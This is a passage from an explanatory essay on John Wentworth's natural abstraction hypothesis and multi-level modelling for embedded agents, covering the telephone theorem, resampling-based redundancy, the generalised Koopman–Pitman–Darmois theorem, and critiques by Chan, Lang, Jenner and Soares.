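# The natural abstraction hypothesis and multi-level models for reasoning about agents

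## What is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and what problem about agents is it meant to solve?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a fairly small set of high-level variables is enough to summarise most physical systems, and that many different kinds of mind will come to use the same ones. An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what some class of predictions needs. An abstraction is natural if a wide range of minds would arrive at it because of the structure of the world. John Wentworth developed the hypothesis. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduces him as an independent AI alignment researcher who focuses on formalising abstraction. The hypothesis belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, beliefs and goals are.

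### A reasoner smaller than its world

Most formal models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same material.

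Emmy's size limits what she can know. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ different states. A world that contains this memory and one more independent bit has twice as many, so the memory cannot have a separate state for every state of the world. This undermines the standard Bayesian account of learning, which starts from a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy cannot store even one such hypothesis. Her beliefs about her surroundings therefore have to be summaries.

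Emmy also needs to predict other agents, whose goals already concern summaries. Whether her neighbour will buy apples today depends on the price, the money in the neighbour's purse and how much the neighbour likes apples, none of which appears in the fundamental equations of physics. A theorist might represent the neighbour's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, but would then need to choose the terms in which to describe the outcomes. The positions of all the particles would not work, because the neighbour cannot observe them and does not care exactly how the atoms inside an apple are moving. Emmy still needs the lower levels, though. If the neighbour slips on a wet floor or comes down with flu, Emmy has to use friction or physiology to explain what the neighbour does next, then translate the result back into goals and purchases.

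Computers are a well-behaved case of such layering, and *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) extends an example of Wentworth's about them. At the lowest level, electrons move through a chip. An engineer can ignore nearly all of that motion and track the voltages at certain points, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an ideal logical circuit. Each step discards an enormous amount of detail but makes predictions about the program only slightly worse. Occasionally the higher-level description fails, for instance when a chip overheats, and the engineer has to go down a level to find out why.

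Demski and Garrabrant call the general version of this problem multi-level modelling and list it as open. They describe it as the problem of how to have "multiple models of the same world at different levels of description" and move smoothly between them. Embedded agents also face other difficulties, such as what to do when they discover that their ontology, the variables and kinds of thing they use to describe the world, does not fit reality.

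Wentworth's hypothesis bears on this problem in two ways. If the world allows small summaries, a small reasoner can have a usable high-level model. And if different minds settle on the same summaries, Emmy can use her own variables for apples and money to express her neighbour's goals, without needing a new set of variables for every agent she meets. The basic hypothesis does not address the rules for passing between levels.

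### Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) defined a natural abstraction as a concept that summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, and that does not depend much on what exactly "far away" means. Wentworth's example was "tree". The position of each molecule in a trunk has some effect on an observer across a field, but the motion of the air in between masks this effect. Only much coarser information, such as the tree's height and shape, reaches the observer.

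A year later Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided the idea into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

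Chan, Lang and Jenner explain the reasoning with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse has no use for the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because noise washes out the tiny effects of those movements before they could reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The cat's position and direction of movement have stable effects at a distance, so a mouse that tracks them has most of what it needs. These two quantities summarize an immense number of atoms (abstractability). A person watching the chase would mention the same two (human-compatibility), and a dog or a robot with quite different purposes would do well to track them too (convergence). Convergence assumes that most minds need to predict similar things from a similar distance, and a flea on the cat would be an exception because individual hairs matter to it.

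A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but one number per gear, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict how a gearbox behaves. Similarly, the speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but Wentworth observes that an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets a consistent speed.

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and he proposed an experiment for each part of it. The test of abstractability would simulate a realistic system in low-level detail and compute how many dimensions the information relevant at a distance has. The test of human-compatibility would check whether a person recognises the summaries this simulation produces. The test of convergence would train predictors or agents in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions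 inside the trained systems. His distant goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and represents them in a standard format.

A summary in the discussion beneath *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an early computation of this kind. Wentworth took a randomly wired network of variables with linear relations and Gaussian noise, and examined the covariance between two far-apart regions of 110 variables each. The covariance had between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This is only mild evidence for abstractability, because the real world is neither linear nor randomly wired. It has almost no bearing on human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. The linear approach did not work out as a general method. When Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the work in March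 2023, they noted that major empirical tests had not taken place, almost two years after Wentworth announced them. The theory has gone further than the experiments. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research that lists work from 2025, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic. Most of the outputs it lists are theoretical, including Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents.

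### The sub-claims, and what would count against them

Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the hypothesis more finely because discussions of it sometimes conflate separate ideas. They distinguish a background claim, abstractability, from two hypotheses, either of which could be true without the other. The universality hypothesis, which has four parts, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is about which mathematics describes those abstractions.

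| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Small summaries of large systems exist and support good predictions | Realistic systems whose distant effects depend on nearly all their detail |
| Universality: shared pool | Most minds learn subsets of one relatively small body of information | Capable minds that predict equally well from largely separate bodies of information |
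| Universality: discreteness | The abstractions in use form a roughly discrete set | Concepts that shade into one another, so that two minds can differ by any small amount |
| Universality: learnability | General-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions | A concept that one general mind uses and another cannot acquire, given the same data and enough capacity |
| Universality: humans and networks | People and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions | Networks that match people at a task by means of variables with no human counterpart |
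| Redundancy | Natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry | A plainly natural concept that no small part of the system reveals |

Hardly anyone disputes abstractability in some form. The simplest argument for it, from Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides of a talk by Wentworth, is that science could not work the way it does unless something like abstractability were true fairly often. A weak version of the shared pool is also hard to deny. Chan, Lang and Jenner grant that most of the possible ways to throw away information about a system would be useless to any reasonable mind. One observer of a gear may track its angle and speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom. They think it is much less clear how far the useful summaries overlap from mind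 to mind.

Discreteness is a much stronger claim. Let ω be the gear's speed of rotation and T its temperature. The claim is that minds track ω and T themselves, though they could instead track a mixed quantity ω^α · T^β, for any numbers α and β. Varying α and β smoothly gives a continuous family of abstractions, each of which keeps slightly different information. If minds used such mixtures, two minds could have concepts that were close but never quite the same, and translation between them would always leave an error.

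Wentworth's main evidence that concepts are discrete is how people learn words. Someone who grew up on a tropical island has no concept of snow, but needs only a few examples to learn what the word means. If there were as many candidate meanings as possible arrangements of molecules, a few examples could never single out the right one. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader compared concepts to compressed images and asked why they should not vary continuously with small changes in a mind's values, senses or training. Wentworth answered with the example of points that fall into six clumps. Different clustering algorithms will draw the edges slightly differently, and cruder ones will find two or three clusters instead of six, but there is no continuous range of answers between six and one. This reply works where the data do fall into clumps, as they plausibly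 do for snow and trees. Colour is a harder case. In *Convergence of abstractions*, the Dovetail research group observes that people who agree about "cat" and "pain" still disagree about whether a given shade is blue or green, or about how "freedom" applies to a given situation.

Learnability is also a bold claim, because it concerns minds that nobody has met yet. Chan, Lang and Jenner add the reservation that a larger mind may track things in more detail than a smaller one can. Comparing human cultures partly tests this claim. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this, and some of them thought the third island was an emergency refuge. The navigators found bird's-eye charts extremely hard to read. So people with the same kind of brain and the same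 task can use different concepts. But the anthropologists eventually worked out what the navigators were doing, as we would expect if learnability holds.

John Maxwell, another of Wentworth's early readers, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. Under the "useful abstraction hypothesis", good low-dimensional summaries exist and are few enough to search through. Under the "unique abstraction hypothesis", each phenomenon has one natural summary, and everyone converges on it. Maxwell accepted only the first, weaker version, partly because competing schools of thought persist within the same science. Charlie Steiner, whose objections Chan, Lang and Jenner report, doubts part of even the weaker version, suggesting that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful, or that AI systems may not learn enough of them.

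All these tests depend on which minds the hypothesis covers. In 2021 Wentworth was unsure, but thought the answer involved limited computation and evolution, broadly enough defined to include the gradient descent that trains neural networks. By 2023 he had settled provisionally on "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". In a distributed system, each of the many parts works with only some of the information, and passing information between them takes substantial resources. Local selection improves a system through small changes to what is already there, as natural selection and gradient descent do. An imaginary computer that simulates every particle falls outside the class, because it has enough resources to pass all the detail along and so doesn't need abstractions. Restricting the hypothesis to this class makes it more credible but also harder to refute. If a sceptic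 finds two minds with different concepts, a defender may reply that one of them lies outside the class, or that the claim was only ever about most minds.

Wentworth's treatment of definitions raises a similar worry. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height, but the law changed when aeroplanes made that unworkable. One of his readers took this to show that concepts shift with people's purposes. Wentworth replied that the concept had not changed, because people are bad at defining the concepts they use and the lawyers had merely repaired a poor definition. He may well be right about this case, but his reply means that disagreement over definitions no longer counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Agreement in behaviour doesn't support it either, since Wentworth says that his claim is about internal structure and that two systems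 could make identical predictions by quite different means. The decisive evidence therefore has to come from examining the internal structure of minds, through neuroscience and the study of trained networks.

### The things people value, and human values

The things people care about, such as trees, money and other people, may well be natural abstractions. That would not imply that human values, meaning the whole pattern of what people want and how much they want it, are a natural abstraction too.

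In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued for the stronger claim. A simulation of every molecule in a person would in some sense contain that person's values, but nobody could point to them. The important question is whether a model has a simple embedding of the values, meaning that they correspond to something easy to pick out, as "tree" corresponds to one neuron or one direction in the internal activity of some neural networks. Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that a person's values are part of the information in the concept "human", just as a tree's branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". In 2020 he estimated a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Given such an embedding, he put the chance that ordinary training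 would produce an AI that pursued those values at 10 to 20 per cent. The chance of both is then 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent.

Wentworth later narrowed the claim. After a December 2021 summary of the hypothesis quoted his 70 per cent, he commented that the figure was for the hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85 per cent. He was less certain that the values themselves are natural, mainly because cultures differ so much. In 2020 he had written about the values themselves, not only their inputs, so the higher figure does not show that he became more confident in the same claim.

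A third figure concerns the hypothesis as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, expects such systems to think in concepts wholly alien to people. In June 2024, Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent (Wentworth 2024, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*). All of these figures are Wentworth's personal estimates, with no calculation behind them that others could check.

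In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky took a more qualified position than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they involve actions, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a machine with nothing like effort might not have. He counts human values as heavily reflective. Another reader answered that a system predicting human behaviour would benefit from representing human values whatever its own internals are like, because people act enough like agents that attributing goals to them is an efficient way to predict what they will do.

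That answer is convincing about goals that show in behaviour, and that is all Emmy needs to predict her neighbour's shopping. "Apple" and "money" have to mean the same to both of them, but she can learn by watching how the neighbour weighs one against the other. A theory of predicting agents therefore depends mostly on the weaker claim, which is about the inputs to values.

### Redundancy and the mathematics of information

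According to the redundant information hypothesis, natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry at once. The standard example is again a rigid gear. A patch of metal at distance r from the axis moves at speed v = ωr, so anyone who can measure v and r for any small patch can compute the gear's angular speed, ω = v/r. The exact velocity of one atom is found in only one place, so it can't be recovered from a distant patch.

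Temperature is redundant too, so every mixture ω^α · T^β is as well. Redundancy therefore at best identifies the pool from which minds draw their concepts, and the claim of discreteness has to explain which ones they use. Numbers pose another problem. A cup, a shoe and a lamp on a table are three things, but nobody could learn "three" by examining the shoe alone. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth was less confident of his formal definitions of redundancy than of most of the other claims.

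Going further requires some probability and information theory, most of which a small example can illustrate. A cat is hiding in the grass to the left or right of a mouse, with equal probability. The mouse cannot see the cat but hears two signals, a rustle and a bird's alarm call. Each signal comes from the correct side nine times in ten, and the errors in the two signals are independent.

The cat's side, X, is a random variable, a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. So are the side of the rustle, A, and the side of the alarm call, B. The entropy of a random variable measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

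H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. The entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely sides and would be 3 bits for eight equally likely hiding places. After the mouse hears the rustle, the probabilities for the cat's side are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, I(X; A) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The two signals also carry information about each other. They agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which gives I(A; B) = 0.32 bits.

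The signals are informative about each other only because both depend on the cat. For a mouse that already knew where the cat was, the rustle would be no help in predicting the alarm call. Mathematicians call this conditional independence:

P(A, B | X) = P(A | X) · P(B | X)

The vertical bar means "given". The mouse never observes X directly but supposes it to explain what it hears, so X is a latent variable, or latent, for the mouse. A latent satisfies mediation if the observed parts are independent once the latent is known, and X satisfies this exactly. A latent satisfies redundancy if any one of the observed parts is enough to work it out. X satisfies this only roughly, since 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X remain after one signal.

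Real systems rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the theory needs a measure of how badly they fail. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution P from another distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes of P with a code designed for Q. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the code assumes 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With the roles reversed it is 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence of the true joint distribution of two variables from the one they would have if they were independent. When this divergence is small, the two variables are nearly independent,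 and theorems about approximate abstractions use it in this way.

Suppose one bird sees the cat and calls out its side. A second bird hears only the first and repeats its call, and a third hears only the second and does the same. Each bird correctly reports what it saw or heard nine times in ten. This sequence is a Markov chain, which means that given any one link, the later links are independent of the earlier ones. Information about the starting point never increases along a Markov chain, and here the three calls carry 0.53, 0.32 and 0.20 bits about the cat.

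A Markov blanket extends this idea to systems that are not arranged in a line. It is a set of variables around part of a system that, given their values, makes the inside independent of everything beyond them. The second bird's blanket is the first and third birds. The cat's blanket can be everything that crosses an imaginary shell around it during the chase, meaning the light, the sound and the tremors in the ground, because any effect the cat has on the mouse must pass through that shell. A larger shell around the first is also a blanket, and a series of ever larger shells forms a Markov chain, so Wentworth's telephone theorem applies to it.

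## Why would most detail about a system stop mattering at a distance?

Physics is local, meaning that one thing affects another only through what lies between them. The mouse can't make out the cat's individual hairs because each layer of air between them adds noise, such as air currents and stray reflections. It can still tell where the cat is because the cat's position affects so much of the light at once.

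Chaos speeds up the loss of detail. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), Wentworth gives the example of a billiard table on which the balls collide without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's angle of travel. If errors in position grow at the same rate, an error of one nanometre, too small to detect with a ruler, grows to about a centimetre after 23 collisions.

Filan, who was interviewing Wentworth, was puzzled that an observer in the same world as the balls doesn't end up knowing their initial state. If the balls obey deterministic laws, their later positions depend very sensitively on their earlier ones, so in a sense the later positions are an extremely good measurement of the initial state. Wentworth asked him to think of the state as a long binary number, of which an observer can read only the first ten digits. In a chaotic system, the first ten digits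 at the second step depend on the first eleven at the first step, and the first ten at the third step depend on the first twelve at the first step. By step 100, the ten visible digits depend on more than a hundred of the original ones, and ten digits can't hold that much information. They might show only whether certain long strings of the original digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Someone who knows all but one digit of such a string can still only guess which. The information about the initial state still exists, but anyone with incomplete knowledge can't use it.

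This scrambling leaves a few quantities unchanged. The total energy of the balls, for example, is the same after a million collisions as it was at the start. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had hoped for a theory of this kind himself before he reviewed Wentworth's in 2023, illustrates this with a box of gas. The task is to predict the velocity of one numbered particle after a long time. A predictor that knows the starting conditions precisely enough and can simulate every collision gets the right answer. Any much weaker predictor, human or superhuman, ends up with the same probability distribution, which depends on the average energy per particle. A slightly cleverer predictor cannot improve on it by discovering a further quantity like energy. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window", though far messier than energy, would resemble it in this respect.

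### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is an attempt to formalize this picture. It is named after the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. The original words are usually lost by the end of the line, though the length of the message may survive.

Suppose an original message M₀ passes through layers M₁, M₂ and so on, forming a Markov chain. The layers might be shells of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a box of gas at successive times. If the first layer carries finite information about M₀, the theorem guarantees that every layer has a summary fₙ(Mₙ) that keeps all of its layer's information about M₀, and that the summaries of successive layers become equal in the limit.

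The proof has four steps:

1. Information about the start never increases along a Markov chain, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. A quantity that only falls, and has a floor, must settle towards some limit. Far enough along the chain, the loss between layer n and any later layer n+k is therefore as small as one likes.
3. This loss equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), the amount that the earlier layer would add for someone who already knew the later one. When it is close to zero, P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊ₖ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ).
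4. The later layer never adds anything for someone who knows the earlier one, because it depends on M₀ only through the earlier one. So P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊ₖ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ), and together with step 3 this gives P(M₀ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ).

The summary fₙ(Mₙ) is P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give to each possible original message after seeing layer n. The proof shows that these probabilities stop changing.

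Wentworth calls the equation fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) a deterministic constraint, and he thinks most human abstractions estimate such constraints. In the box of gas, they include the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The theorem would explain why chemists and engineers describe a gas by these quantities, or by equivalent ones such as temperature, density and pressure.

However, the constraint has to hold only in the limit, which matters when information travels in many copies. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of one millimetre. No string matches its parent exactly, but the average length in each generation is much steadier, because the errors in a large generation mostly cancel. The variance of the average,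 in square millimetres, is ½ after the first generation, ½ + ¼ after the second, and approaches 1 as the generations continue. So the average of a very late generation is still as accurate as a single copy of the original string. If each string had only one successor, the standard deviation of the error would be ten millimetres after a hundred cuts.

This example also shows that information can survive many steps without every step preserving some quantity exactly, contrary to a popular interpretation of the theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the probability of exact equality between successive summaries can be zero at every step. They add that Wentworth knew this and had devoted a section to it, but left it out of a later summary of the result.

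One reader objected that lost information can come back, because a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. This is true of a single message, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. A layer has to include everything through which the past can affect the future, and that includes the speaker's memory of the word. Real layers are therefore large. In a world with memories, books and photographs, a snapshot must include all of them to make the sequence a proper Markov chain.

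Leon Lang made a more damaging criticism in a comment beneath *The Telephone Theorem*. He found the mathematics "pretty tautological", though the proof was not trivial to him. The first property holds because the conditional probabilities of M₀ given a layer obviously contain everything the layer reveals about M₀. The second amounts to saying that the amount of information can't keep decreasing forever. Lang suggested that Wentworth really wants to replace those probabilities with something like a temperature, a volume or an average, and the theorem gives no method for finding such quantities in a general system. Lang also noted that the theorem summarizes distant layers in order to predict the source. A mouse instead needs a summary of the nearby cat that will predict many different things elsewhere.

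### Finite distances

A toy system shows how much depends on taking the limit. Its state consists of two bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. At every step the first bit flips with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.001, independently of each other. A bit that flips with probability p per step differs from its starting value after n steps with probability

qₙ = ½ [1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

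and the information it still carries about that value is 1 − H(qₙ) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Steps | Bits left of the first bit (flip probability 0.1) | Bits left of the second bit (flip probability 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

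An observer ten steps away should track the second bit and forget the first, so by any everyday standard the second bit is the right abstraction of this system. But the telephone theorem does not identify it, because all information about both bits is lost in the limit. The summary that the theorem guarantees is therefore empty, and it gives all four starting states the same probability whatever the observer sees.

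Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the same difficulty with a gear. Its rotation speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise, just like the jiggling of a single atom. Distance in time has the same effect, since hardly anything about the gear will matter at the heat death of the universe. Most abstractions people use concern intermediate distances, such as a few feet, where the theorem does not directly apply.

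The second bit stands out because the two flip rates differ by a factor of a hundred. The total information falls from 2 bits to 0.93 within ten steps, then takes another ninety to fall to 0.56. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest that people developing a finite theory might look for plateaus of this kind. But not every system has them. If the state had a hundred bits, with flip rates spread smoothly between 0.1 and 0.001, the information would fall gradually and there would be no distance at which a natural set of bits to keep stood out. The theorem holds for both systems, so we would have to study the world to find out which one it resembles more.

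### Information that survives resampling

The summary in the telephone theorem also depends on the direction in which the layers run. In the AXRP interview, Filan gave Wentworth the example of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting an episode of *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Layers that run along the first beam preserve the episode, layers along the second preserve the heart rates, and layers in most directions preserve neither. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the episode is still a natural abstraction, one that belongs to a particular cone of air, much as a gear's speed belongs to the gear and not to a person outside the gearbox.

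In 2022 he proposed a definition with no direction in it. The system is first divided into variables X₁, …, Xₙ (a choice that itself affects the answer). A procedure then picks one variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new value from its probability distribution given all the others. After many repetitions, the redundant information in the system is whatever information about the initial state remains in the final one. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions, so they want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly. Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that persists however long the procedure runs.

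Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people, and we discard one genome and redraw it given the rest. Wherever all the others agree, the new genome will agree with them. Where a tenth of them have some mutation, the new one will have it with a probability of about 10 per cent, whether or not the discarded genome did. Redrawing therefore preserves what people have in common but loses the peculiarities of individuals. The speed of a gear likewise persists, because we can still infer it from any other patch of the metal.

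Even occasional errors can break the conservation. Suppose one variable is the result of a coin toss and the other is a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing either variable from the other always reproduces the original result. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a one in ten chance of introducing an error, and information about the original result is lost at the same rate as the first bit in the table.

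Having more copies slows the loss. Suppose a stick has 10,000 independent measurements, each with a typical error of one millimetre. Each round of resampling redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. The average measurement changes by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre per round. These random changes add up to about a tenth of a millimetre after a hundred rounds and more than a millimetre after ten thousand. With infinitely many measurements, the average would not change. So in a finite system, whether a piece of information counts as redundant depends on how long the process runs compared with the number of parts.

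Wentworth argued that redundant information, defined in this way, includes every summary that the telephone theorem could produce, whichever direction the layers run. Redrawing a single variable disturbs at most one layer in a sequence, and the later layers still carry the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought this plausible but had only a proof sketch, and were not sure it could be turned into a full proof. They also noted that the definition is too broad. If every variable in a system had one exact duplicate, all the information in the system would count as redundant. Redrawing several variables at a time would help, but the definition would then have to specify how many.

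Soares pressed Wentworth on the version of the argument for infinitely many variables, and concluded that it worked only for a literal infinity of them. He built an example in which the mutual information in the infinite system differed from the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones. The world contains only finitely many windows, so it is unclear how the result could explain the concept "window". Physicists often use equations that work well in finite cases and misbehave at infinity, which Soares accepted, but this argument had the reverse problem. He thought somebody could probably repair the theorem. Wentworth has since moved to another formalism, natural latents, which applies to finite collections of variables.

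### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

A second line of work concerned the form that abstractions take. Suppose a scientist has a million measurements from a normal distribution and wants to estimate its mean and variance. She can discard the measurements once she has computed their average and the average of their squares, because those two numbers contain everything relevant to her estimate. Statisticians call this kind of summary a sufficient statistic. If X is the data and θ the unknown parameters, a summary G(X) is sufficient when P(θ | X) = P(θ | G(X)).

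The normal distributions belong to a larger class, the exponential families, whose members have the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp[f(θ) · g(x)] / Z(θ)

Here g(x) is a short list of features of one data point, f(θ) gives each feature a weight, h(x) is a fixed baseline and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum of g(x) over all the data is then a sufficient statistic, and its length stays constant however large the sample grows. Dudley (2013) bases his account in *Exponential families* on this property. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, is a converse. It states that, for independent samples from a single distribution and under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic of bounded length.

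Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that are neither independent nor identically distributed, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers contains all the information about θ in the n variables, and n is much larger than D, then nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form. When no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit made of simple logic gates, k is about 6, so if ten numbers were enough to summarise a million gates, fewer than 360 gates could be exceptions. The result depends on interactions being sparse. The forum essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* describes models that have compact summaries without being exponential, including some with power-law distributions. The variables in these models are not independent of one another.

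The idea had a precedent in physics. In a 1962 paper (listed in the bibliography *Sufficient Statistics*), Benoit Mandelbrot derived the Gibbs distribution, the standard formula for the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature, from the requirement of a finite-dimensional sufficient statistic. Wentworth hoped for something similar across all natural abstractions. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), he conjectured that, once the high-level variables are known, the low-level details follow the most random distribution compatible with them, which would have the exponential form. A mind, or a program searching for abstractions, could then store a few features and weights instead of an entire probability distribution.

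Wentworth's main argument combined the two lines of work. Resampling preserves some summary of the initial state, and if that summary is small and the resampled variables still interact only with their neighbours, the generalised theorem applies. He acknowledged that the exceptional variables were still a problem, and that it was unclear whether resampling and the telephone theorem would pick out the same abstractions once approximation came in. By March 2023 he had also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof that the interactions stay local was wrong, and that he thought the whole conjecture had an 80 per cent chance of being false. The generalised theorem still stands, but its connection with abstraction is now speculative.

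Soares had found a different problem, one that a correct proof would not have fixed. The theorem assumes that a small summary exists. Let Θ be the information that makes distant parts of the world independent of one another, and G a summary of what some local observation reveals about Θ. The theorem needs a small G, but Wentworth had been reasoning as though a small Θ were enough. Soares wanted to know why such small summaries exist so often, so to him the theorem came close to assuming the answer. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitted that he had kept failing to distinguish the two quantities.

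### How small is the summary?

Abstractability requires the summary to be small, but the telephone theorem puts no limit on its size. If every layer copies the one before it perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary is as large as the original message. Many systems come close to this. A hard disk, for example, keeps trillions of bits almost unchanged for years. In an idealised gas whose particles collide with smooth, rigid walls but not with one another, each particle's speed never changes, so there are at least as many conserved quantities as particles. Real gases have short descriptions because their particles do collide with one another, a physical fact that doesn't follow from any theorem about Markov chains.

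There is no obvious way to measure how small a summary is. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that a single real number can encode any list of real numbers, for example by taking a digit from each in turn. Counting the numbers in a summary is therefore meaningful only if we restrict how the summary may encode the system, for example by requiring the encoding to be smooth. Counting bits avoids this problem, but the count then depends on how precisely we need to know each quantity.

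In February 2022, Wentworth wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven" for worlds with local laws, but conceded in the same passage that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that abstractability is the claim that this dimension is low, so he had not yet proven it. They believe that the world does have small summaries at large distances, but they base this on intuition and examples, and advise readers to give the theorems little weight as evidence.

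Soares was harsher, though he liked Wentworth's intuitions and thought the questions important. He called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" and said the mathematics was at most suggestive to someone who already shared the intuitions. He considered a charitable reading, that Wentworth was offering some beliefs and, separately, some results that felt related to them, but Wentworth rejected it when commenting on a draft. Soares also doubted that a repaired theory would show that different minds converge on the same abstractions. He guessed that a notion of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would include a great many other things, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it noticed.

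Wentworth conceded most of the technical points when he replied to Chan, Lang and Jenner. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had treated deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimension because they usually do in physics, though arguably not in general. The finite case had also proved harder than he expected. He defended his informality, saying he had always thought finite approximations were the right setting and saw little value in polishing proofs for the wrong one. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it means the size of the summaries still has to be measured, and his own measurements gave mixed results. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to compute the natural abstractions of the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules, and basically failed. By his account, an attempt to find "local" abstractions in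 an image-generating network went quite well, but as of his 2022 update he had not written up either experiment.

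## When can one agent's concepts be expressed in another's?

Two agents can make the same predictions using different concepts. Suppose one mouse believes that a cat, on the left or the right, causes both the rustle in the grass and the bird's alarm call. A second mouse doesn't know that cats exist, and believes that the bird listens to the rustle and calls out the same side 82% of the time. The two mice assign the same probability as each other to every combination of rustle and call, so no record of rustles and calls, however long, could show which mouse is right. But the second mouse has no concept that means "the cat is on the left". Its closest concept is the side of the rustle, which is not always the cat's side.

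The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous. It also arises in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements, such as scores on a battery of tests, by a few hidden factors. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) describes how the factors remain partly indeterminate even when a statistician knows how many there are and has settled how to separate them.

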